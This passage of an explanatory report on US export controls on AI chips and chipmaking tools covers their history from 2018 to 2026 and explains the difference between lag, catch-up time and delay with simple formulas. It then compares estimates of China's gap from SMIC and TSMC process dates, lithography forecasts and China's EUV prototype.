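# How many years US export controls delay China's AI computing capacity: the estimates and how they are made

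## What the export controls restrict, and what "years behind" can mean

US export controls on AI computing require companies to get a government licence before sending certain chips, chipmaking machines or software to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. It usually applies a "presumption of denial" to the most advanced goods, so the licence requirement amounts to a ban. The US government began working to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China in 2018, and has openly aimed the rules at China's AI industry since October 2022 (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025).

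People who argue about whether the export controls work tend to cite how many years behind China is. Since 2022, US officials, think tanks and chip companies have given estimates ranging from "nanoseconds" to fifteen years. The estimates differ mostly because some measure manufacturing processes, while others measure single chips, yearly output, or all the computing power ("compute") that Chinese firms can use. Most of the figures describe the size of the gap, not how much of it the controls caused.

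### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend are examples of AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors for training and running AI models. Making one involves chip design, fabrication, memory production and packaging, usually by different companies in different countries.

Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon design chips with specialised software, then send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. China's most advanced is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which is partly state-owned.

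The foundry uses light to print the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. This step, lithography, is the one China finds hardest to replace. Foundries name each generation of their process, or node, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. The newest nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a laser in these machines vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and mirrors steer it onto the wafer. One machine costs between $150 million and $400 million. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines send 193 nm light through lenses, and the better models sharpen the image with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer.

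A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times, which is called multi-patterning. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on a DUV machine the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories therefore use one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also adds another chance of a defect. SMIC has sold 7 nm chips made this way since 2022, without any EUV machines. The lack of EUV has made China's advanced chips expensive and scarce, which is one reason why counting chips and comparing nodes give such different measures of how far behind China is.

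The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. With slower memory, an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars sits idle much of the time. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market.

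Packaging, the last step, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base, close enough for data to move between them at full speed. TSMC's version, Chip on Wafer on Substrate, is the usual design for packaging advanced AI chips.

The controls now apply to all of these steps. Restrictions on lithography and other machines limit fabrication, and since December 2024 they have also covered equipment for making HBM and for advanced packaging. A separate ban covers the HBM itself. Rules on design software apply to the first step, and another rule stopped Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, from having its chips made at TSMC, a foreign foundry. The best-known restrictions block imports of finished chips rather than limiting production.

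A ban on finished chips can cut the flow of compute into China within months, and the US can lift it just as fast. A ban on chipmaking machines takes years to show an effect, because it works by preventing Chinese firms from equipping factories and their engineers from learning the newer process. Those firms would not recover the lost years if the ban were lifted.

### The controls from 2018 to November 2026

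The first of these controls was formally a Dutch decision. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, according to a report cited in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The Dutch government had given ASML a licence to sell such a machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American effort to block the sale. US law applied to a foreign-made product only if American components made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and a Commerce Department audit reportedly found that the EUV machine was below that threshold. American officials instead held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, and in July 2019 they gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired unused on 30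 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of firms to which suppliers may not send US goods without a licence. The listing did not stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, because TSMC made the chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department announced, in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, that it would extend the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with US technology or software. This extension, known as the foreign direct product rule, covered TSMC because the company relied heavily on American equipment. The rule took effect on 15 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). Foundries had 120 days to ship chips they had already started making to Huawei's designs, the trade publication Converge Digest reported.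 In August the department widened the restriction to stop Huawei from buying comparable chips designed by other firms.

At the time of the cut-off, China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, was slightly ahead of its American counterpart, Nvidia, in the process node of its best AI chip. Allen notes that Huawei's first Ascend 910, a 7 nm AI chip, came out in mid-2019, while Nvidia did not sell a 7 nm AI chip until 2020. But TSMC made the Ascend, and China was years behind in what its own factories could make. Allen has reason to call the cut-off temporary. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips for Huawei before the scheme ended in 2024.

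The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to the whole of China, whereas earlier controls had targeted single companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists restrictions on advanced chips, items for Chinese supercomputers and chipmaking tools. Suppliers needed a licence to serve any factory in China that made logic chips with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nm or below, and the bureau set similar thresholds for two kinds of memory. Americans also needed a licence to support work at such factories. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main makers of chipmaking tools, reached an informal agreement with Washington in January 2023, then introduced their own controls. The Dutch did not extend theirs to a wider range of advanced DUV machines until September 2024, and Chinese chipmakers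 stocked up in the meantime.

The 2022 rules set two tests for finished chips. One was speed, which the Bureau of Industry and Security now expresses as total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The other was the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The ban applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. On 17 October 2023, the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is speed relative to the area of the chip. It also required a licence for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Nvidia responded with a slower chip, the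 H20.

Chinese buyers could still purchase HBM, and did so in large volumes, until the package of 2 December 2024 restricted its sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the package also covered 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, and added 140 names to the Entity List. Suppliers could still sell HBM2, which dates from 2016, under tight conditions, but CSIS reports that the package banned anything newer. Several of the new equipment controls were expressly intended to make multi-patterning harder.

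The rules had moved in one direction until 2025, when they began to go back and forth. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In May the administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. In July it said it would license the H20. But according to Brookings, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

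On 8 December 2025 the administration went further, announcing that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire describes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever cleared for China. Case-by-case licensing began in January 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping those chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

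That same week the US extended the controls to cover remote use of chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still rent time on one in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as bringing such rentals into line with the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, or a set of linked data centres, that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards.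 Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers that have American parents. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of past rentals "contestable".

The controls may change again. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the rental rule on 17 November. It also reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said at the end of the month that Washington would tighten controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

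### Lag, catch-up time and delay

When someone puts China five years behind, the number can carry any of three meanings.

"Years behind" can mean a **lag**, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If Chinese firms have as much compute at the end of 2026 as American firms had in 2021, the lag is about five years. A lag is a statement about the past, so in principle anyone with good records can check it.

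"Years behind" may mean a **catch-up time**, which is how long the follower will need to match the leader. This is a forecast that depends on how fast both grow from now on. If the follower grows no faster than the leader, it will never catch up, however short the lag.

"Years behind" can also mean a **delay**, the part of the lag caused by the export controls. Measuring the delay requires an estimate of how much compute China would have had without the controls. China's chipmakers already trailed TSMC before 2018, so some of the lag would probably exist anyway.

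People often confuse these meanings in debate. A listener who hears "five years behind" can easily take it to mean that China will catch up in five years, or that the controls have delayed China by five years. But the phrase describes a lag, and the size of the lag doesn't determine either the catch-up time or the delay.

### The arithmetic

For compute, a few lines of algebra connect the three quantities. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's total grows g-fold every year. Going back one year divides the leader's total by g, and going back two years divides it by g twice. The lag is the number of such steps that brings the leader down to the follower's present level, which means that g raised to the power of the lag must equal R. Taking logarithms gives:

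lag = ln R / ln g

If the leader's compute doubles every year, a follower with a tenth as much is ln 10 / ln 2, or 3.3, years behind. If the leader's compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the same tenfold gap is only 1.6 years. The faster compute grows, the fewer years a given gap represents, so a short lag can still mean a very large difference in what each side can run.

Now let the follower grow f-fold a year. Each year the ratio between the two shrinks by a factor of f/g, and the follower draws level once those yearly factors multiply up to R:

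catch-up time = ln R / ln(f/g)

If a leader doubles its compute every year and a follower with a tenth as much triples its own, the follower catches up in ln 10 / ln 1.5, or 5.7 years. Over that time, the leader's compute grows about 51-fold and the follower's about 510-fold. If the follower also only doubles its compute each year, it stays at a tenth of the leader's level and 3.3 years behind.

The table shows how much depends on the follower's growth rate. Every row starts with a tenfold gap and a leader that doubles yearly, so the starting lag is always 3.3 years.

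| Follower's yearly growth | Lag one year later | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.7 years | never |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | never |
| 2.2-fold | 3.2 years | 24 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.0 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 4-fold | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |

The catch-up time equals the lag only in the last row. The two are equal when the follower's growth factor is the square of the leader's, such as fourfold when the leader doubles, or nearly eighteenfold when the leader grows 4.2-fold. Anyone who reads "3.3 years behind" as "level in 3.3 years" is assuming growth that fast, probably without noticing.

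The catch-up time is also more sensitive to errors than the lag. If an analyst miscounts chips and the true gap is twentyfold instead of tenfold, the lag rises by one year, to 4.3 years, when the leader doubles yearly, and by about half a year when the leader grows 4.2-fold a year. But if the leader doubles yearly and an analyst expects the follower to grow threefold a year when the true rate is 2.5-fold, the estimated catch-up time for a tenfold gap will be 5.7 years instead of ten. Nobody forecasts the growth of Chinese chip supply closely enough to rule out an error of that size.

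Delay takes one more quantity. Call R₀ the ratio there would have been without the controls. If the leader's own path would have been the same, then:

delay = ln R / ln g − ln R₀ / ln g = ln(R/R₀) / ln g

If the gap is tenfold today and the leader's capacity doubles every year, China is about 3.3 years behind. If the gap would have been fourfold without controls (an invented figure), China would have been 2 years behind anyway, and the controls account for the other 1.3. Researchers can estimate today's gap (R) and the leader's growth rate (g) from chip sales and data-centre records, but they can't observe what the gap would have been without controls (R₀).

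### Where the formulas can mislead

The main assumption is steady growth. The lag can be found without it if there is a good record of the leader's past compute, by looking up when the leader passed the follower's present level. Without such a record, the lag has to be calculated with the formula, which gives the wrong answer if the leader's growth has recently sped up or slowed down. The catch-up time always requires the assumption because it depends on future growth. China's supply of compute fits this assumption poorly, with sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter and none planned for the next. A growth rate from the months when H200s were arriving would give a much shorter catch-up time than one from the months after.

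Both formulas also treat compute as one number, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. A thousand slow chips count the same as a hundred chips that are ten times as fast, although the thousand need more power and more connections between them. The answer also depends on which chips are counted. The installed base, all the chips a country or company has in use, can give a very different ratio from the chips made in a single year. If Chinese factories had made almost no AI chips for years and then suddenly reached half of the leader's yearly output, their accumulated production would still be far below half of the leader's. Imported, smuggled and rented chips have the opposite effect, because they raise the compute available to Chinese firms above what Chinese factories have produced.

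The formula for delay also has a weakness, because it assumes the controls don't affect the leader's growth. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines, it would have driven down profits in advanced chipmaking, and Western firms would probably have invested less. If so, the controls have changed both sides of the ratio, by raising the leader's capacity as well as lowering China's.

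Anyone estimating the delay also has to specify which controls are hypothetically removed. Without only the rules of October 2022 and their successors, Chinese firms could buy H100s, but SMIC would still have no EUV machine and Huawei still could not openly order from TSMC. Without any of the controls since 2018, SMIC might have had its first EUV machine in 2019 and years of practice with it by now. Allen thinks it possible that Chinese chipmakers would then be at or near parity with the world's best, in which case the controls would account for nearly all of today's lag in chipmaking.

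## Estimates from chipmaking processes and lithography machines

The oldest way to estimate China's lag compares chipmaking processes and needs no data on compute. An analyst finds the most advanced process that SMIC is running and calculates how many years earlier TSMC first ran an equivalent process in volume. The result is usually about five years. Most estimates of ten or fifteen years are for how long China needs to build its own EUV machines.

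### SMIC's dates minus TSMC's

TSMC announces when each process enters volume production. According to its 2020 annual report, N7, its first 7 nm process, entered volume production in April 2018, and N7+, the first EUV process that any foundry offered to customers, did so in 2019. N6, a denser relative of N7, and N5, TSMC's first 5 nm process, followed in 2020. N5 started in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*.

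SMIC is more secretive, so outsiders date its processes by buying Chinese phones and examining slices of their processors under an electron microscope. They have found three generations of 7 nm-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported N+1 chips in mid-2022. N+2 appeared in August 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. N+3 is in the Kirin 9030 of the Mate 80 Pro Max, according to TechInsights' teardown *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025).

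The lag is five years and four months for 7 nm (April 2018 to August 2023). It is about five and a half years for 5 nm (second quarter of 2020 to late 2025), if N+3 counts as a 5 nm process.

SMIC's N+3 probably shouldn't be counted as a 5 nm process. Node names aren't measurements, and TechInsights found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 107.7 million on TSMC's N6, and put TSMC's N5 at about 138 million (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). N+3 is therefore slightly denser than N6 and about 18 per cent less dense than N5.

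The title of that teardown shows how easily one measurement can mislead. SMIC's N+3 has 38 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than the denser version of Intel's 18A process, even though N+3's finest wires are closer together. They are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm on Intel's newest processors, which are made on 18A.

| SMIC milestone | TSMC milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First N+1 chips, mid-2022 | N7 in volume, April 2018 | about 4 years |
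| N+2 in a phone, August 2023 | N7 in volume, April 2018 | 5.3 years |
| N+3 in a phone, late 2025, matched to N6 | N6 in volume, 2020 | 5 to 6 years |
| N+3 in a phone, late 2025, matched to N5 | N5 in volume, second quarter of 2020 | about 5.5 years |
| N5's density, which no known SMIC chip had reached by December 2026 | N5 in volume, second quarter of 2020 | at least 6.5 years |

The estimated lag also depends on when it is calculated. It is counted from the date TSMC was running an equivalent process, so it grows by a year every year until a chip made with a new SMIC process appears, and then it drops. In autumn 2025, SMIC's most advanced known process was still N+2, equivalent to what TSMC was running in April 2018, so the lag was about seven and a half years. The Kirin 9030 cut it to about five and a half. Estimates published when a new Huawei phone comes out therefore show the lag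 at its lowest.

Some analysts measure the gap in chip generations instead of years. G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said in 2024 that Chinese chipmakers were "still two generations behind", as they had been five and ten years earlier. TSMC has since moved to 2 nm, which puts it three full generations ahead, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

### First chip, first product, high volume

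A foundry passes several milestones with each process, often a year or more apart. Shilov (2018), in *TSMC: First 7nm EUV Chips Taped Out*, reported that as of October 2018 TSMC planned to start "risk production" of 5 nm chips, a trial run on a process it had not fully proven, in April 2019. Volume production began about a year after that date. A fair comparison uses the same milestone for both companies, but many comparisons don't. Comparing SMIC's first N+1 chips in 2022 with TSMC's volume production in 2018 gives a lag of four years, which is too short because a process's first chips come before volume production.

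High-volume production is a much harder standard to meet. By July 2020, about 27 months after starting 7 nm production, TSMC had made a billion working 7 nm chips for well over 100 products, according to its *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020). Analysts expected Huawei to ship 7 million Mate 60 Pro phones in 2023 and perhaps 40 million in 2024. At one processor per phone, those shipments would require 47 million chips, about a twentieth of TSMC's total. SMIC also made other 7 nm chips, so the gap was smaller than this, but SMIC had clearly not reached TSMC's 2020 level.

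Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, reports that China as a whole was still making fewer than 20,000 wafers at 7 nm and 5 nm-class performance in February 2026 (the industry normally counts wafers by the month). The government aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

The lag is nearly impossible to calculate once "at good yield" is added to the standard, because SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called N+2 a real high-volume process with strong yields. But TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) cites reports that 7 nm yields were reducing SMIC's profit margins more than two years after the Mate 60 Pro came out. If Patel is right, SMIC reached the standard in 2023 or soon after. Otherwise, SMIC may not have reached it yet,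 in which case the lag is more than eight years and growing.

### ITIF's five years

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated in *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (August 2024) that SMIC was about five years behind the leaders in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips (processors rather than memory).

ITIF did case studies of several Chinese chip companies, which it picked at random from an EU list of the world's biggest spenders on research. It also interviewed experts on the Chinese industry, held a roundtable with them, and examined data on patents and scientific articles. None of these methods obviously gives a number of years, and ITIF footnotes the five-year figure to an essay that Hanna Dohmen and colleagues had published in *Foreign Affairs* the month before. ITIF then used the figure to correct other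 estimates. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, had put China about ten years behind in January 2024, and ITIF thought the real gap was probably half that. Patel had put SMIC "at worst only a handful years behind TSMC", and ITIF replied that most analysts would say closer to five than two.

The ITIF figure is more a summary of expert opinion than a measurement, but it agrees with the dates of SMIC's and TSMC's processes. When ITIF published, SMIC's best process was N+2, and products using it had first gone on sale 5.3 years after TSMC's N7 entered volume production.

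ITIF's figures for the rest of the industry vary widely. Chinese firms were only about two years behind in designing logic chips for phones and AI, according to a summary of ITIF's report by IET, the British engineering institution. For high-bandwidth memory, ITIF cites an investment director's estimate of a ten-year lag. For chipmaking machines, it cites a commentator who thought Chinese firms might be as many as five generations behind.

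The dates for lithography machines support the same conclusion. China's oldest lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), reportedly had a 28 nm machine in December 2023. TSMC was making 28 nm chips by 2011, so the lag was at least twelve years. The report about SMEE's machine is doubtful because it came from a shareholder's online post that soon disappeared.

China's lag in the same year ranged from two years to more than a decade across chip design, manufacturing processes, memory and chipmaking machines, so a single figure for "chips" omits these differences.

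### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC never received the EUV machine it ordered in 2018 and reached 7 nm with DUV machines instead. TSMC had also used DUV for its N7 process, and introduced EUV a year later with N7+. SMIC has continued to advance its processes with DUV past the point where TSMC switched to EUV.

In the simplest form of multi-patterning, each exposure prints lines in the gaps left by the one before. For its tightest layers SMIC uses a cleverer version, self-aligned quadruple patterning, which STEEL Team and colleagues reconstructed from the spacing of the transistors on N+3:

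1. A DUV machine prints temporary ridges 128 nm apart, which is well within its range.
2. The foundry coats the ridges with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on their side walls, and then removes the ridges themselves. Each ridge leaves two thin lines behind, so the lines are now 64 nm apart.
3. The foundry repeats the trick with those lines as the ridges, and ends up with lines 32 nm apart.

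The film's thickness sets the spacing, so the pattern can be finer than anything the machine could print directly. This requires many additional coating and etching steps and more masks (the stencils that carry the pattern), and small errors carry through from one step to the next. SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC's N6 process achieves about the same density with wires that need only double patterning.

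The extra steps also lower the yield. The American Enterprise Institute's figures for a 7 nm chip imply that making one without EUV takes roughly 12 to 36 more exposures. If each extra exposure spoiled 1 per cent of the chips (an invented figure), 12 would reduce output by 11 per cent and 36 would reduce it by 30 per cent. TSMC replaced DUV layers with EUV layers on N6 to improve yield and shorten production time, according to its annual report.

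The only public figures for SMIC's most advanced yields are rumours. TrendForce (2025) repeats a report, traced to unnamed institutional investors, that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and have yields as low as 33 per cent. The two disadvantages multiply, so if TSMC's yield on a similar chip were 80 per cent (again an invented figure), each working SMIC chip would cost 1.5 × 80/33, or about 3.6, times as much.

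Those figures may overstate the problem, because they were about a 5 nm process and what SMIC shipped was closer to 6 nm. But Tom's Hardware reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights still expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its closely packed wires.

Chips with the same transistor density can also differ in performance. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the Kirin 9030 performs like the chip in an Android flagship phone from three years earlier. Apple's small low-power core does 20 per cent more work than Huawei's largest core while using less than a quarter of the electricity. The difference comes partly from Huawei's designs and partly from SMIC's process, and a teardown can't fully separate the two.

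### Forecasts of ten to fifteen years

In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC that "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West" because of the ban on EUV exports. The English wording is a machine translation in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*.

Fouquet's sentence mixes all three meanings of "years behind". "Will lag" describes a future lag. Fouquet also attributes it to the ban, which makes it sound like a delay. A reader could easily take it as a catch-up time, with China drawing level between 2034 and 2039. The Tom's Hardware headline used the present tense, describing an existing lag, while the TrendForce (2024) headline presented the lag as the effect of the ban. Gelsinger's ten-year figure, from eleven months earlier, was a lag for the Chinese industry as a whole.

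In September 2026, analysts at the investment bank UBS thought that China could produce immersion DUV machines, which have water between lens and wafer, in high volume within two to five years, but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), they judged China's capabilities comparable to ASML's in about 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV systems. This puts China about 22 years behind in lithography. If China also took 15 years, it would start mass-producing EUV machines in about 2041.

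Patel is more optimistic about China's progress. In March 2026 he predicted that China would have DUV machines made entirely in China and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. But "pre-commercial" could describe any EUV machine ASML had between 2006 and 2019, so China could still be more than a decade from useful production even if the prediction comes true.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip at the time of the report.

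China's government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to a Reuters report posted on the industry forum SemiWiki. Reuters added that even 2030 would be years earlier than analysts had expected, because they had thought China would need a decade to match the West.

The comparison is between a prototype and mass production. If a prototype makes a working chip in 2030, SMIC would still be behind TSMC, which sells millions of chips made with EUV. ASML's history gives an idea of how long it takes to get from a prototype to mass production.

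### ASML's history as a yardstick

In 1999, ASML joined an American-led industry consortium on EUV that had formed two years earlier. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006, its first full prototype in 2010, and a machine for high-volume production from 2017. Chipmakers first used that machine to make chips for sale in 2019, 13 years after the first demonstration machine shipped, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020.

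Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use this record to forecast when Chinese EUV machines will make chips at 5 nm or better on a large commercial scale. One of their methods takes the 23 years from the consortium's formation to TSMC's 5 nm production and adds them to the date China's effort began. The other matches the Shenzhen prototype to an ASML machine of similar maturity and adds the time ASML needed from that stage.

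| Chinese starting point | ASML period added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2038 |
| Huawei takes a central role, 2021 | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2044 |
| Prototype of 2025, if equal to a 2008 demonstration machine | 2008 to 2020, 12 years | 2037 |
| Prototype of 2025, if equal to a 2006 demonstration machine | 2006 to 2020, 14 years | 2039 |

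The results run from 2037 to 2044. If Fouquet meant a catch-up time, his range of 2034 to 2039 overlaps with the early end.

All four rows are based on ASML, the only company that has succeeded in building commercial EUV machines. Canon and Nikon tried and failed. A forecast based on ASML's timetable assumes that China will succeed too, so in that respect these dates are optimistic about China's progress.

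The estimated dates may be too late in other respects, because China has advantages that ASML lacked. Low and colleagues point out that Chinese engineers already know what works. For instance, they don't have to repeat ASML's trial of xenon as the source of EUV light before it settled on tin. The Shenzhen team also includes former ASML staff, without whom, insiders told Reuters, the prototype would have been "nearly impossible". About 100 recent graduates there take ASML parts apart to learn how to copy them. The state's main chip fund has $48 billion to invest in its current phase, with lithography among its targets, whereas ASML's suppliers had to risk their own money on a technology that might never have been profitable. ASML also had no AI systems to write its software or run its simulations. Low and colleagues treat the effect of AI as a large uncertainty, since much of the work still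 depends on physical experiments.

The strongest reason to expect a later date is the work that remains after a machine first works. ASML spent years refining its machines inside the factories of TSMC, Intel and Samsung, all of which invested in the company. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines wherever they could get ASML's. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a domestic machine. China's suppliers are also weak in areas such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. They have less than 1 per cent of the market even for the types that DUV machines use, and have barely started on those for EUV.

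In October 2026, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it described as 90 per cent Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that this performance is far short of what a chip factory needs. The light source is also only one component of an EUV lithography machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade the US and its allies that the controls are pointless. He said an earlier Chinese DUV machine had also caused a stir but, as far as he knew, had never gone into mass production.

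### China's own DUV machines

DUV machines will probably matter more to China's chip supply over the next few years. SMIC's 7 nm lines run largely on imported DUV machines, so the number of machines it has limits how many chips it can make. China bought about 180 between 2021 and 2024 and can still import some older models. If those imports stopped, China would have to wait for domestically made machines to add more 7 nm capacity.

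Low and colleagues also used ASML's history to forecast when Chinese DUV machines will make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, and estimated 2032 to 2038. The most advanced Chinese design they knew of came from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, and they judged it similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to produce a machine that could make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began volume production three years later.

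A month after that forecast, a source told Reuters that China had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines. Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, makes them. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Yuliangsheng had been aiming for mass production in 2027 at the earliest, so the project seems to be ahead of schedule.

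ASML makes 130 machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), so calling five machines "mass production" is an overstatement. At 20 a year, China would need nine years to build as many as it imported between 2021 and 2024. Potkin's source said that the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts similarly said that a handful of tools is little evidence of yield and reliability over thousands of wafers.

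The news makes the early end of the 2032 to 2038 forecast more plausible, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which is for 7 nm chips in commercial quantities. UBS's estimate of two to five years is shorter because it was for high-volume production of the machines, whether or not they could make 7 nm chips.

### How five and fifteen years can both be right

SMIC's process is only five or six years behind TSMC's because SMIC makes chips on ASML's DUV machines. China's toolmakers, who have to build such machines themselves, are much further behind. The Shenzhen prototype of 2025 matches ASML machines from 2006 to 2008, a lag of 17 to 19 years, and UBS's comparison puts the lag at 22 years, so fifteen years is if anything too low an estimate for Chinese lithography.

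The two lags may also converge. If SMIC got no further than N+3 until Chinese EUV machines were making 5 nm chips in 2037, it would then be where TSMC was in 2020, and its process lag would have grown from about five and a half years to 17. In that scenario, an estimate of a five-year lag in 2025 and an estimate of a fifteen-year lag in the late 2030s could both be accurate.

Whether it happens depends on how much further SMIC can improve its processes with DUV. STEEL Team and colleagues outline a next process, N+4, that would reach the density of TSMC's N5 without EUV. It would need quadruple patterning on more layers and would probably take longer to develop than N+3 did. If N+4 shipped in 2028 (a hypothetical date), SMIC would be eight years behind TSMC. A later process, N+5, would move some of the wiring to the back of the chip and match the less dense version of Intel's 18A.

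Huawei has a more ambitious plan to stack layers of transistors and match the density of the 14A generation, the one after 18A, by 2031. But it counts the transistors in every layer against the area of a single layer. By the same count, a chip that AMD planned for 2026 has over 50 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than Huawei promises for 2031.

If SMIC reaches N+5, the process lag could stay well below fifteen years even if China never builds a commercial EUV machine. Comparing dates would then understate how far behind China is, because SMIC would reach each density at a much higher cost than its rivals.

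## Estimates from comparing AI chips

AI developers buy chips rather than manufacturing processes, so many analysts compare the chips directly. They find the Nvidia chip that a Chinese chip matches, then count the years between the two releases. Most such estimates from 2025 and 2026 put Huawei three or four years behind Nvidia. This gap is shorter than SMIC's five- or six-year lag behind TSMC, partly because a designer can make up for an old process by putting more silicon into each chip.

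### Ways of matching two chips

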